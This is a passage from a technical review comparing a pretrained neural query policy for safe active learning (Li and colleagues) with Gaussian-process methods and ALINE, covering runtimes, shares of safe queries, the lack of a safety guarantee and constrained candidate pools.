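Li and colleagues tested safe learning on two artificial functions, aerodynamic data on a booster rocket, Bosch's engine data and the fuel injection system. They repeated every task five times with different initial data, starting each run with five safe readings, or ten for the injection system. All methods used γ = 0.05. Li and colleagues trained one policy for each number of inputs, on a desktop computer with a graphics card.

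| Task | Inputs | Queries | Training time | Error compared with an ordinary GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simionescu function | 2 | 30 | 2.5 hours (shared) | Similar |
| Townsend function | 2 | 30 | 2.5 hours (shared) | Slightly worse |
| Booster aerodynamics | 2 | 30 | 2.5 hours (shared) | Similar |
| Engine roughness | 3 | 60 | 4 hours | Similar |
| Fuel injection | 7 | 100 | 12 hours | Slightly worse |

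On every task, more than 95% of the policy's queries were safe, and they always produced more accurate models than random safe queries did. The policy was 10 to 600 times faster than the other methods, which all ran the conventional loop with models that included an ordinary GP refitted at every query, a GP with hyperparameters from the network of Bitzer and colleagues, a sparse GP, and a mixture of 30 GPs. Two pretrained transformers that predict f and q directly gave mixed results. On the two artificial functions, they either learned poorly or made unsafe queries.

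On the injection system, the policy took less than 0.1 seconds per query, while the GP with predicted hyperparameters, usually the fast option, took about 8.4 seconds. Much of that difference comes from the search. The test used a pool of a million random input histories. The GP had to score all of them, while the program only had to find the one closest to the policy's proposal. A swarm search like the one in the previous section would evaluate a few thousand inputs, so a GP could be much faster on this task than the comparison suggests.

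In a set of tests without safety constraints, the policy took less than 0.3 seconds for 20 queries, the GP with predicted hyperparameters less than 3 seconds, the ordinary GP less than 50 seconds, the sparse GP less than 120 seconds, and the mixture 16 minutes. The sparse GP was slower than the ordinary one because it needed more optimiser iterations to fit, and with so few readings, using 15 inducing points only slightly reduced the computation for each factorisation.

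The comparison omits a GP with fixed hyperparameters that is updated exactly after each reading. By the previous section's calculation, each update takes about half a millisecond per model for 5,000 candidates, so such a GP could probably match the policy's speed on the two-input tasks. It would need suitable hyperparameters before the run, whereas the policy can adapt its queries to the readings within the range of functions it trained on.

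Pretraining saves time overall only if people use the policy often. Li and colleagues calculate that the safe policies must be deployed 9 to 15 times before the time saved over an ordinary GP equals the training time. Each deployment consists of five runs, so this takes about 45 to 75 runs. The calculation matters less when the machine must have its next query within a fraction of a second, because a slower method can't be used there.

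### No safety test during the run

The trained policy does not enforce any constraint. Penalties of this kind encourage a network to satisfy a constraint but do not guarantee it, and *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026) warns that the outputs can violate it badly. While a conventional program can stop when no candidate passes its test, the policy always returns a point, with no estimate of how likely that point is to be safe.

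The reported shares of safe queries support a tolerance of 5% per query, but not a much stricter one. Five runs on the injection system contain 500 queries, so a safe share just above 95% would allow more than 20 unsafe ones. By the union bound, γ = 0.0005 would keep the probability of any unsafe query in a run of 100 to at most 5%. A GP user can make that change immediately by raising c, but a policy user has to train again, and the test with γ = 0 suggests that the new policy would learn f less well.

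The tests also matched the training conditions closely. All initial data came from the central fifth of each input's range, where the simulated systems are usually safe. For the artificial functions, Li and colleagues scaled the safety values by their standard deviation over the whole domain. An engineer with a new machine would have to guess that scale, because measuring it would require unsafe queries.

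Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no theoretical safety guarantee, but they argue that existing guarantees typically assume good hyperparameters are chosen before the run, which rarely happens in real applications. This is a fair comment on common practice. The ordinary GP in their comparison refits its hyperparameters after every query and uses a single-query tolerance, so SafeOpt's theorem does not cover it either.

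The reply is weaker as a defence of the policy, because the policy needs similar knowledge in another form. The general training distribution contains no lengthscale below 0.2. If the real q varies faster than that, an ordinary GP can shorten its lengthscale to fit the readings, but the policy's weights stay fixed. For the injection system, each input's training lengthscale came from a range within 50% of a value chosen for that system. An engineer who can supply such ranges could also give a GP a fixed lengthscale from the short end of each one.

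The reply also does not apply to LoSBO, whose guarantee does not involve hyperparameters. Unlike SafeOpt, the policy has no safety guarantee even if every assumption is correct. It can propose an unsafe input even on a function from its training distribution, because the network only approximates the best score and the score allows some risk in exchange for information.

### Choosing from a pool

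*ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) pretrains a transformer that both chooses queries and predicts the function. It has no safety function. ALINE scores every candidate in a finite pool, whereas the policy of Li and colleagues outputs any point in a continuous domain. It is trained by reinforcement learning, and the reward after each reading is the increase in the log probability that its predictions assign to the true values at a set of target inputs. A user can change the target during deployment, for instance from predicting the function to estimating its lengthscale.

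On functions like those in its training, ALINE was about as accurate as the best GP method. It had lower errors than the alternatives on three of four unseen standard test functions. On the fourth, the Three Hump Camel function, it did worse because the outputs went beyond the range of the training functions. A safe policy could fail for the same reason and make unsafe queries.

In the unconstrained tests by Li and colleagues, their policy matched ALINE on the booster data (both had an error of 0.17) and clearly beat it on a sine function (0.14 against 0.38). With five inputs and 40 queries, ALINE took about 350 hours to train, and their policy took two. ALINE used four times as many training steps and was also trained to make predictions. Each trained version covers only one budget.

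Huang and colleagues report that their ordinary GP, refitted at every step with a pool of 500 candidates, took 1.7 seconds for 50 queries on two-input functions, or about 0.03 seconds per query. ALINE was only nine times faster. The ordinary GP in the other study took up to 2.5 seconds per query. The computers and candidate pools differed, but the size of the gap suggests that the speed-up from a pretrained policy depends heavily on how efficiently the researchers implemented the GP.

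With a pool of candidates, the program can enforce a known constraint by deleting forbidden candidates before ALINE chooses. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning*, on a search for a signal source with a limit on the distance between consecutive queries. The restricted ALINE gathered less information than a method that planned ahead under the limit, and the gap widened as the limit tightened. They explain that deleting options forces the policy into sequences of queries that were absent from its training. If the safety constraint is unknown, the program would also need a safety model to decide which candidates to delete. Scoring the whole pool with a GP would bring back much of the computation that the policy was meant to avoid.

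Checking only the policy's proposal would take far less computation. With 100 readings and given hyperparameters, factorising the matrix takes about 330,000 operations and testing one input takes about 10,000 more. That is less than a millisecond at one billion operations a second. If the proposal failed, the program could move it towards a known safe input until it passed. LoSBO's slope test could also check the proposal, without a GP. Li and colleagues did not try such a check. It would restore an explicit limit on risk, as reliable as the safety model behind it. But frequent corrections could slow learning for the reason Guo and colleagues give, which is that the policy would have to continue from queries it did not choose.
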